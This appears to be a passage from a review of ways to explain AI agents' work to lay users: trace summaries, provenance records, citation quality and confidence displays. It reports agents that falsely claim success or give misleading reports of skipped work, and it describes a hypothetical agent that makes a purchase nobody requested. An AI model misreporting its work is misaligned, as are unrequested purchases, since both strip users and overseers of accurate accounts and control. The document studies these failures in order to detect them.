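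The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. According to a company blog post by Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5 reported a dishonest-summary rate for code of 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of the 53 runs where it skipped files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure combines many kinds of misbehaviour, so it is weak evidence about self-reports.

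Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for misleading reports, neither of which they tested. During training, a grader that cannot check the work may score a convincing report higher than an honest account of what is missing. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Reporting the work as done would then have earned the same reward as doing it, and the difference would appear only on longer, more tedious tasks. OpenAI gave the first explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

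### An account by another model

If a different model writes the summary, the agent's report can mislead that model too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents whose results a program could check against a database. On one set of everyday app tasks, agents that signal completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Models that judged these runs treated confident closing language as evidence of success. They also gave credit for long, complex sequences of actions, including some in which the agent had read data but changed nothing.

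Vineis and colleagues therefore make the second model collect evidence before it writes any prose. Their method has six stages.

1. A program converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. It marks each piece of text as a user request, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response, which keeps what the agent wrote apart from what the tools returned.
2. A model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one by one. Some concern the content of the answer and others its form.
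3. For each step, a model proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled, judging by its next action. It also proposes evidence for each requirement. Every proposal must include a pointer to the part of the trace that supports it.
4. A program discards proposals with missing or unsuitable pointers. In an optional further check, the evidence counts only if the passage really implies that the requirement is met.
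5. Fixed rules turn what remains into one label per requirement and step.
6. A model writes an explanation of each step and a short account of the whole run, with instructions to use nothing outside the resulting report.

For a requirement *r* at step *t*, the label is

*γ*ₜ(*r*) = *f*(*β*ₜ(*r*), *ε*ₜⁱⁿᵗ(*r*), *ε*ₜᵉˣᵗ(*r*)).

Here *β* is 1 if the agent acts as though the requirement is settled, *ε*ⁱⁿᵗ is 1 if there is internal evidence, and *ε*ᵉˣᵗ is 1 if there is external evidence. Each is otherwise 0, which gives eight combinations. The examples in the last column are invented.

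| *β* | *ε*ⁱⁿᵗ | *ε*ᵉˣᵗ | Label | Example: the youth price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully grounded | A page lists $30; the agent notes it and moves on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self grounded | The agent notes its own estimate and moves on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded | A page lists $30; the agent moves on without a note |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap | There is no price yet, and the agent keeps looking |
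| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | There is no price or estimate, but the agent moves on |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed internal evidence | The agent notes an estimate but keeps looking |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence | A page lists $30, but the agent keeps looking |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed recognition | A page lists $30 and the agent notes it, but keeps looking |

The method treats the first four labels as agreement between behaviour and evidence, and the last four as mismatches.

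### The youth price, step by step

Applied to the five-step aquarium run, the rules would give the requirement "find the price of a youth ticket" the following labels.

| After step | What the agent does next | *β* | *ε*ⁱⁿᵗ | *ε*ᵉˣᵗ | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2: a page mentions a reduced price but no amount | Opens the ticket calendar | 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap |
| 3: the calendar gives the adult price | Searches for the youth price | 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap |
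| 4: the search finds no price | Calculates with 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded |
| 5: the calculation returns 191 | Gives the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | Self grounded |

After step 4, the agent acts as if it has a price, but the trace doesn't contain one, so the label is "ungrounded". One step later, the 30 in the calculator counts as internal evidence, so the label could change to "self grounded" even though the agent has learned nothing new. If the log also included a note from the agent explaining its estimate, the label could be "self grounded" as early as step 4.

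The optional check in stage 4 might prevent this. A 30 inside a sum hardly implies that the aquarium charges $30, so a strict checker would reject it as evidence and keep the label "ungrounded". But the result depends on how the model words the requirement, because an estimate could satisfy "settle on a youth price" but not "find the aquarium's youth price".

Because the method counts "self grounded" as an agreement, it records a mismatch, "missed internal evidence", when the agent writes down an estimate but sensibly keeps searching for the real price. An interface for lay users would do better to show "self grounded" as a warning in plain words, such as "The agent supplied this number itself."

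The assumption about residency would probably get no label. The family never mentioned where it lives, so a list of requirements made from its request would not include residency. If the agent had used the $16 discount price, the label would be "externally grounded", although the price does not apply to this family. Vineis and colleagues say their method does not judge whether the final answer is correct.

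### How well the method works

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from three agents answering questions that required tools or facts from several sources. The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool use, and the plan-and-act agent follows a plan and reviews its progress. The TRAIL traces came from an existing collection and mostly record the agent's reasoning, without explicit calls to outside tools. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did all the writing.

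The full method produced an account of every run. When the researchers gave the model the raw trace and asked for an explanation, it failed on 99 of the 548 runs (18.1%), even with 20 attempts at each. Some of these failures occurred because the longest traces exceeded the 250,000 tokens that the free version of the service accepted. When the same model received the traces in standard form and had to fill in the structured report in one step, it failed on 14. Standardising the traces may therefore have prevented many of the failures without any analysis of evidence, and a model that accepts longer inputs might avoid them too.

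The quality of the reports is better evidence for the method. For 32 traces, a person built a reference report by hand, and the researchers calculated

fidelity = requirements that the generated report represents correctly / requirements in the reference report,

with both numbers added up over all the steps.

| Agent | Full method | One prompt, same report format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 0.904 | 0.075 |
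| Plan-and-act | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 0.644 | 0.046 |
| All | 0.816 | 0.061 |

The single prompt scored very low partly because the marking was strict. One wrong status or pointer made the whole entry count as wrong, so a score of 0.061 does not mean that 94% of the report's statements were false. The lower score on the TRAIL traces makes sense, since the method separates the agent's words from the tools' output, and there is less to separate when a trace is mostly the agent's words.

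People also rated the finished prose, and their ratings suggest that a summary can seem complete or clear and still be unsatisfactory. They judged that 73% of the directly prompted accounts contained the essential information, but that 46% were unfaithful to the trace. They found only 31% satisfactory overall, compared with 97% for the full method. A third version applied the careful writing stage to a poor report, which the model had filled in with one prompt. The writing was nearly as good as in the full method, and raters found 87% of these accounts clear, but they found only 55% satisfactory because of the poor report.

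Another model rated the same accounts and was much more lenient than people. Among the directly prompted accounts that both had rated, the model approved 83% and people approved 22%. The model did better when it had the evidence in the full method's structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 accounts that people had judged unfaithful. This fits Advani's finding that models judging a run rely too much on how the story sounds.

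The study did not test whether lay readers understood the accounts, although Vineis and colleagues designed the method for end users. Raters judged whether the accounts were faithful, complete and clear, but nobody had to predict what an agent would do next, find an error or decide whether to rely on an answer. The ratings show that the full method gives readers a better account than a single prompt does. The study leaves open whether the family would notice the word "ungrounded" or act on it.

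### Choosing examples of behaviour

An account of one run cannot show what an agent usually does. Older research tried to show this with short clips of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Many of these agents played games. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the reason for using clips: watching an agent for whole episodes is tiresome and mostly uninformative.

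In 2018, Amir and Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, a program that chooses the clips automatically. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines its output as a set of *k* clips, each showing *l* consecutive situations and the actions that the agent took in them. The choice depends on *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The importance of a situation, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out, is

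*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), taken over all possible actions *a*.

HIGHLIGHTS goes through a recording of an agent and keeps the most important situations, along with the moments around them. It measures importance as the gap between the agent's estimated scores for its best and worst moves. In a game, an agent walking down an empty corridor might estimate 100 points for its best move and 95 for its worst, so the importance is 5. Next to an enemy, the estimates might be 100 and 0, so the importance is 100. Once the summary is full, a new situation replaces the least important one if it scores higher.

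Choosing situations by importance alone can produce five clips of nearly the same narrow escape. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the set and keeps the more important of the two. The set then includes some less important situations but covers more of what the agent does.

Studies have found that HIGHLIGHTS helps people understand what agents can do, according to *I Don't Think So* (2021). The paper also points out that the clips of two agents can look the same even if one agent is much better, because the agents may behave alike at the obvious turning points, such as escaping from danger, and differ greatly elsewhere. It proposes showing the situations in which the two agents would act differently. This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, and it would suit someone choosing between two products.

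Later researchers still used a small selection but changed how they made it. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) considers how people infer behaviour from examples, since the best clips let a viewer work out the rest of the agent's behaviour. It also cites evidence that people can learn to anticipate an agent if they see enough examples, but that some behaviour never becomes fully predictable. *Integrating Policy Summaries* adds information about the different rewards behind the agent's choices, and *From Actions to Words* replaces clips with written summaries.

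*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that importance scores tend to pick out extreme behaviour. This is helpful when mistakes have serious consequences, but viewers may think that the agent is constantly in crisis. The scores also come from the agent's own estimates. If the agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, its estimates will be close together and the program will probably skip that situation, even though viewers most need to see it.

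Language-model agents don't normally supply such estimates, so HIGHLIGHTS can't be applied to them directly, but the idea could still be useful. Before someone first uses a shopping agent, the product could show them three runs: one where the agent found every price, one where it guessed, and one where it asked a question. These examples might help a lay user understand the agent better than a general notice that AI can make mistakes would, though the company would have a motive to choose flattering ones.

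### Brevity, completeness and links back

Every summary has a limit on its length, whether in seconds of video or in sentences, so the question is what to keep. The measure of importance in HIGHLIGHTS suggests an answer for written summaries too, which is to keep whatever could change the result most. With the invented prices used earlier, residency changes the family's savings by $64 and the choice of membership by $50. If the youth price could be anywhere from $20 to $40, it changes them by $80. The aquarium run then fits into two sentences:

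> You would save about $191 with the Family membership, if you pay non-resident prices. I found no youth ticket price and assumed $30.

This summary leaves out nearly all of the trace, including every page the agent visited, but keeps the estimate and both assumptions. It is complete enough for the family's decision, though not for a developer who needs to know why the search failed.

Links back to the record can make a short summary safer, because readers can open the details they want. The pointers in the Vineis method would make these links easy to add. In the programming session that Zhang describes, a link from "Integration Tests Converted" to the changed files would have let the user find the deleted test. But the user would still have had to open the link and know what to look for. In the earlier studies of linked displays, people checked faster but did not catch clearly more errors.

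Even well-designed links let a reader check only what a summary includes, not what it omits, because each link is attached to a statement in the summary. If the agent doesn't mention the nine files it never opened, the reader has no link to follow to find out about them.

Software can fill some of these gaps with counts. Smyth and colleagues used tool calls to work out which files each agent had touched, without using a model. A product could print a similar count, such as "Opened 31 of 40 files", beside the agent's report. The count would need careful wording, since in 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it had read less than half of the lines. This approach also works only for tasks with parts that a program can count. The aquarium task has three prices, so the line could read "Prices found on a website: 2 of 3", with a link to the search that failed.

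## Provenance: showing where a claim, an action or a file came from

Provenance is the record of where a claim, an action or a file came from. A claim's provenance is the source that supports it, such as the web page that lists a price of $249. A product needs this record for each price before it can display "Prices found on a website: 2 of 3". An action's provenance is who asked for it, what permission allowed it and what data it used. A file's provenance is who or what made it, with which tools, and whether those tools included AI.

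PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), can describe where a claim, an action or a file came from. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing with an origin, such as a web page, a price or a file. An activity, such as a search or a calculation, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. People and organisations count as agents, so the family and the aquarium are agents as well as the AI.

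In PROV, the hypothetical aquarium run looks like this.

| From | Relation | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $191 | was generated by | The calculation |
| The calculation | used | $249, $40 and $30 |
| $249 | was derived from | The membership page |
| $40 | was derived from | The ticket calendar for a Saturday in June |
| $30 | was generated by | An estimate |
| The estimate | was associated with | The AI agent |
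| The AI agent | acted on behalf of | The family |
| The membership page | was attributed to | The aquarium |

Following these relations back from the $191 leads to the aquarium's page for two of the prices and to the AI agent for the third. Few lay users would want to read such a table, but a program could use it to label the $30 as an estimate.

PROV describes where information came from, but not whether it is correct or relevant. The $16 discount price would be correctly traced to the aquarium's website, even though it doesn't apply to this family. The record also contains only what someone chose to log. The empty residency box could appear as a setting that the ticket calendar used, but only if the software recorded each page's settings.

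### How an answer gets its citations

A product can look for sources before or after the model writes an answer. In the first approach, known as retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant pages and adds their text to what the model reads. The model then writes the answer and marks which page goes with which sentence. In the second, software searches for pages that resemble the finished answer.

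Ding, Facciani and colleagues used the second approach in an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). They shortened ChatGPT's answer to three sentences, sent it to a search engine and attached the top results as citations. A page found this way may confirm the answer, but the answer did not come from it.

Readers may not realise that the links in an AI's answer can come from a different system than the one that wrote it. In interviews reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), one participant said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". Yet in the paper's main experiment, ChatGPT wrote the answers and Perplexity, an AI search engine, separately supplied the links. By Fok and Weld's argument, this hardly matters if the link lets the reader check the answer. It matters more to someone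 who takes the link as evidence that the AI did its research.

Finding the sources first doesn't guarantee that they support the answer either. The model may fill a gap from its training, merge two pages or attach one link to a sentence that makes two claims. In the aquarium run, it could write "Adults pay $40 and youth $30" and cite the ticket calendar, which supports only the first price. Software that looks for sources after the answer is written may match the topic instead of the claim. It could easily link a sentence about youth tickets to the page on planning a visit, which gives no price.

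*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and European Broadcasting Union, 2025) gives many examples of sourcing failures. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked four assistants' answers to questions about the news. In one answer about fires in Los Angeles, Google's Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News, but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC. Perplexity answered a question about the name "Gulf of America" with nine links to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The answer referred to only three of them, and the others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references that merely look like research "ceremonial citations".

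One error the study found was unrelated to the quality of the links. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not. An agent could similarly conclude that there is no discount because a ticket page doesn't mention one.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

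Researchers commonly use two measures:

- citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations;
- citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that make a claim.

Suppose the aquarium answer gives each of its three prices in a separate sentence, with correct links for the $249 and the $40 and no link for the $30. Its precision is 2/2, or 100%, and its recall is 2/3, or 67%. If the agent adds a link from the $30 to the page on planning a visit, precision falls to 67% and recall stays the same. A product can therefore get a perfect precision score by leaving its guesses uncited, and a reader who checks every link will find nothing wrong with them.

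When Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines in 2023, now several generations old, citation precision was 74.5% and recall was 51.5%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises later results for agents that write long research reports. On a 2025 test with 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% by Claude with search. On a 2026 test based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests measure different things, so the lower score does not mean that citations became worse. Even at 94%, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that do not support their claims, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

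A citation can link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The models had the most trouble with the last of these. When they searched more extensively, their factual accuracy fell, while the links remained as likely to work and to be relevant. A user in a hurry can easily miss these errors, because they are likely to open a link, see a page on the right subject and stop there. Users also have no reason to check less when a model has searched for longer.

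The BBC/EBU figures are closer to everyday use because they come from the free versions of the assistants. The journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Perplexity and Copilot. These rates include answers with no sources at all as well as answers with bad citations, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link to any source.

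The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Each one asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which is not how most people phrase their questions. Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it.

The assistants were already improving. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026, when the assistants they described were a year old.

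### What citations do to readers

Most readers don't open source links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they open them. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, people clicked on a source in about 26% of the tasks that offered sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked at all. The rate was 64% in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people thought aloud on a video call. People apparently check more when someone is watching, so small supervised studies may overstate how much links help.

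The main experiment asked each person eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered each question, with or without an explanation and with or without three links, and was correct half the time. The last column below is the first percentage minus the second, so a higher number means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

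| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative numbers arise because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which few displays do. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation or highlighting them, since a satisfying explanation may make people less inclined to look at the sources.

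Even with sources, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. When they clicked on a source for a wrong answer, they reached the right one 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may reflect how careful they were. The conditions were also favourable, because the links all worked and led to relevant and mostly accurate pages. A reader who opened one therefore had a good chance of finding that the AI was wrong. If a product's answer misstated its source, the link could still be real, but the error would be harder to spot.

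Contradictions within an answer helped people reject wrong answers without clicking anything. The wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Including the figures in an answer lets readers check it on the spot. The family can redo the sum behind the $191, but doing so won't reveal that the $30 is a guess.

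Links may also increase trust among people who never open them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 people asked their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Roughly half of those shown citations saw pages that matched the answer, and the rest saw pages the software had drawn at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

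The results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which states that the increase in trust held even for random citations. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with matching ones. When they had checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. But people checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. Those who did not check could hardly have known that a citation was random. Trust was also lower when people checked, but this may be because doubtful people check more. The study did not record whether the answers were right, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

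Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found something similar in a much larger group. Users of a public website asked questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search and voted for the better one. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes and modelled them with

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*₁ − *s*₂ + *β* × *d*,

where *P* is the chance that the first answer wins, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the general strengths of the two systems, and *d* is the difference between the answers in some feature, on a normalised scale. A positive *β* means that users tend to prefer answers with more of that feature.

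Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported their claims (*β* = 0.273 versus 0.285). Between two equally strong systems, a one-unit advantage in either kind would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

This is a correlation, and users may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons. A language model also judged which citations were relevant, and it did so for only about 800 conversations. But companies train and select their models partly on what users prefer, so even a mild preference of this kind could encourage citations that are only for show.

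### PaperTrail: matching each claim to evidence

If readers rarely open links, a product could do more to match claims to sources for them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a system that does this for answers about scientific papers. A model splits each paper into separate claims, and a program finds the sentences that support them. When the AI answers a question, a model splits the answer into claims too and pairs them with those in the papers. The display shows the paper claims that the answer covers on teal cards and the relevant claims that it omits on red ones. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

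The red cards are unusual because ordinary citations show only what supports an answer. For the aquarium run, red cards could show that a Dual Plus membership costs $199 and that Washington residents pay a different price. The family would learn of both assumptions without having to think of them, if the agent had opened pages containing those facts.

The participants, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, used AI to edit a draft about Mars missions. Each did one task with PaperTrail and another with a simpler display that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence.

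| Measure | Source passage | PaperTrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly reduced usability and participants' trust in the AI, but not their confidence or their reliance on it. They went on using the AI's text much as before.

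Reliance here means the share of the draft that a participant left alone:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced / words in the longer of the two texts).

The score ignores minor words and doesn't measure quality. Someone who checks a sentence, finds it correct and keeps it gets the same score as someone who never read it. The result therefore shows only that the extra scepticism did not lead to more rewriting, not that it was useless. With 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

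Participants also had only about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half mentioned the shortage of time, and one said it had led them to depend on the AI more and check less. The participants were experts who read papers for a living, so lay users might find the red and teal cards even more tiring, though a ticket price is far easier to check than a claim about the design of a Mars base.

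### Links, quotations, highlights and warnings

The four usual ways to display a source differ mainly in how much of the checking they leave to the reader.

| Display | What the reader has to do | How the $30 might appear | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link | Open the page and find the passage | With a link to the page on planning a visit | Most readers never open it |
| Quoted passage | Compare the claim with the quotation | Next to "Reduced price for youth" | The quotation leaves out a condition |
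| Highlighted source | Read the passage on its page | With the same words marked on the page | The highlight is on the wrong passage |
| Mark on unsupported claims | Notice the mark | "No source found for this price" | The mark is missing, or appears too often |

A quotation seems the best default for a simple fact such as a price, because the reader can compare it with the claim without leaving the answer. Software should copy the quotation from the source page instead of letting the model write it out. In the BBC/EBU study, Gemini changed the wording of a quotation from a French radio programme. An automatic search of the source for the exact words could have caught this.

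A quotation can still leave out a condition that changes its meaning. If the agent used the $16 discount price, a quotation reading "Youth, $16" would look convincing. A highlight on the page would at least show the price next to the words about Microsoft employees. Highlighting is better when a fact applies only to some people, as prices, benefits and medical advice often do. However, the study of HANSEL found that highlighted pages can make people faster and more confident without making them clearly better at catching errors.

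Marking unsupported claims addresses a weakness of the other three, which draw attention to the claims that have sources. In Kim and colleagues' study, which did not test such marks, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. People can evidently treat missing sources as a warning when an entire answer has none, but they are less likely to notice one unsourced sentence among ten with links, so the product has to point it out.

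It is hard to decide when to mark a claim as unsupported. If a program flags every loose paraphrase of a source, readers learn to ignore the marks, so Martin-Boyle and colleagues set a lenient threshold. But a lenient program misses some unsupported claims, and readers may take the absence of a mark as approval. Numbers are a good place to start because software can search for them exactly.

### Who asked for an action, and who allowed it

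If the agent goes beyond the comparison and buys the Family membership, an execution trace would show the purchase, but the family would also want to know whether anyone had approved it. A delegation record stores the request behind each action, the permission that covered it and the data involved. In PROV, the family could find who started the task by following the "acted on behalf of" relation from the agent that made the payment. An invented record might contain these two entries.

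| Action | Request behind it | Permission | Data used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the ticket calendar | Compare passes with daily tickets | Browse public websites | None |
| Buy the Family membership, $249 | None | Spend up to $300 on the stored card | Card number, home address |

The second entry shows why the request and the permission need separate columns. Months earlier, the family had given the agent permission to spend the money, perhaps for groceries, but nobody had asked for a membership. A log that recorded only whether the agent had permission would show nothing wrong.

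*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that keep provenance records. PROV-AGENT puts an agent's actions, the prompts and calls to its model, and the data into one structure. Another project shows users what a computer-using agent did, which resources it accessed and what permissions it had, so they can look for risks and repair damage afterwards.

Atlas was built for researchers who leave an agent running for hours. It links each output to the decision that produced it, and each decision to the original goal. In a test with 14 researchers, participants reported that they understood the agent's decisions better than with an ordinary chat and file display, and that the work was less demanding. These are self-ratings, so they don't show whether participants actually understood the decisions better. The links would also be useful to the family, who could click on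 the $249 to see the point where the agent chose the Family membership over Dual Plus.

A record of delegation is of little use in a dispute if the company can rewrite it. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source program by Brian Kuan that makes changes to an agent's log detectable. It adds one line to a file for every action and approval. Each line includes a hash of the line before, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the content. In simplified form, the fingerprint of line *i* is

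*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *r*ᵢ is the record on that line, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone changes line 6 from "bought without approval" to "bought with approval", its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in line 7. Anyone with the file can run this check without the company's permission.

A company that holds the only copy of the file can defeat this check by deleting a line and recomputing every fingerprint after it. Zorz's article presents this as a problem of missing records, but a company could hide altered records the same way. An outside witness can expose such changes by regularly storing the number of records and the latest fingerprint, which a rewritten file won't match. But the witness can't reveal an action that the program never recorded, or one that the company removed before the witness next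 stored these values. Kuan, the article's main source for the demand for such logs, hopes to fund the project by running a witness service.

A lay user can do almost nothing with a chain of fingerprints. A product could run the check and display "Log verified", but the user would have to trust the badge. Logs can also be too long to read. Kuan points to a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions in five days. Reading them all at one per minute would take more than 12 days without a break. Halo-record also replaces values with fingerprints and redacted summaries, which protects private data but leaves less for an ordinary reader to understand.

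Lay users benefit indirectly. If the family disputed the $249 charge, its bank could ask for the log and check it for an approval. The family needs something much simpler, such as a list of purchases, each marked "You approved this" or "You did not approve this", and a button to withdraw the permission. The secure log makes it riskier for the company to mislabel purchases on that list.

### Content Credentials and AI labels

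An agent may also hand over a file, such as a picture, a spreadsheet or a report. Content Credentials record a file's origin using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that includes Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The software that makes or edits the file attaches a record, which can include the tool, the date, the edits and whether AI generated the content. The record contains a hash of the file, and the software signs the record with a secret key. A viewer can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

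The protection works only while the record stays attached. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and some websites remove it when a user uploads a picture. A file without credentials could therefore have come from a camera, an AI model or another source.

Labels such as "made with AI" are simpler and more visible. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey across nine countries in which an average of 24% of people had seen such a label on news content in the past week. But one label usually covers many kinds of AI use, from correcting the colours of a photograph to inventing the whole scene.

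People tend to treat information about where something came from as a judgment of whether it is true. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed social media posts with and without provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures, because they confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

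Where a file came from and whether its contents are true are separate questions. An untouched photograph can carry a false caption, and an AI-generated chart can contain the right numbers. If the agent saved its comparison for the family as a signed PDF, the credentials could correctly identify the product that made it and the date. The $30 would still be the agent's guess, and the valid signature would show only that nobody had changed it afterwards.

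## Displays of the model's confidence and internal state

The $30 youth price has no source page, so the family cannot check it by following a link. A product could instead show how uncertain the model was when it wrote the price. Such a display reports the model's state rather than its actions or sources. Confidence is the most familiar example, but researchers have also built displays of what a chatbot assumes about its user and of traits such as flattery or empathy.

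### Where a confidence estimate comes from

*U-Lens* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in long AI answers, lists three ways to show confidence: numbers, graphics and wording. For example, an answer about aquarium costs could read "$191 (60% confident)", highlight the figure that rests on a guess, or say "I'm not sure, but it seems you would save $191". All three need an estimate of confidence, which usually comes from the model itself.

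| Estimate | How to obtain it |
| --- | --- |
| Token probability | Read the probability that the model gave to its answer, compared with the alternatives |
| True-or-false check | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true" |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure" |

A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure to get, but Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that it tends to be less accurate than the model's probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that it also shifts with the subject and the rest of the conversation.

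Probabilities measure how strongly the model favours certain words, which may not be what users mean by confidence. By the time the agent writes "$191", the calculator has already returned 191, so the probability of that figure could be close to 100%, even though the 30 the agent typed a step earlier was in doubt. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues more generally that the usual measures come from classification tasks and miss an agent's repeated decisions about whether to act, gather evidence, check its work or ask for help.

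### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it marks "90%" should be correct.

| Label | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% confident | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% confident | 40 | 22 | 55% |

Both labels are too high. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving more weight to labels that appear more often:

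ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers with label *m* and *N* is the total. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the labels are off by eight percentage points on average.

A rival product could label every answer "70% confident". If 70 of its 100 answers are right, its calibration error is zero, but users can't tell from the labels which 30 are wrong. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The rival's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, while the badly calibrated product's is 0.64, so the badly calibrated product would be more useful to a family deciding whether to check the $191.

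*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of AUC, which here measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At that level, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its right answers. Showing a doubtful answer with a warning therefore seems better than hiding it, if people respond sensibly to the warning.

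### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

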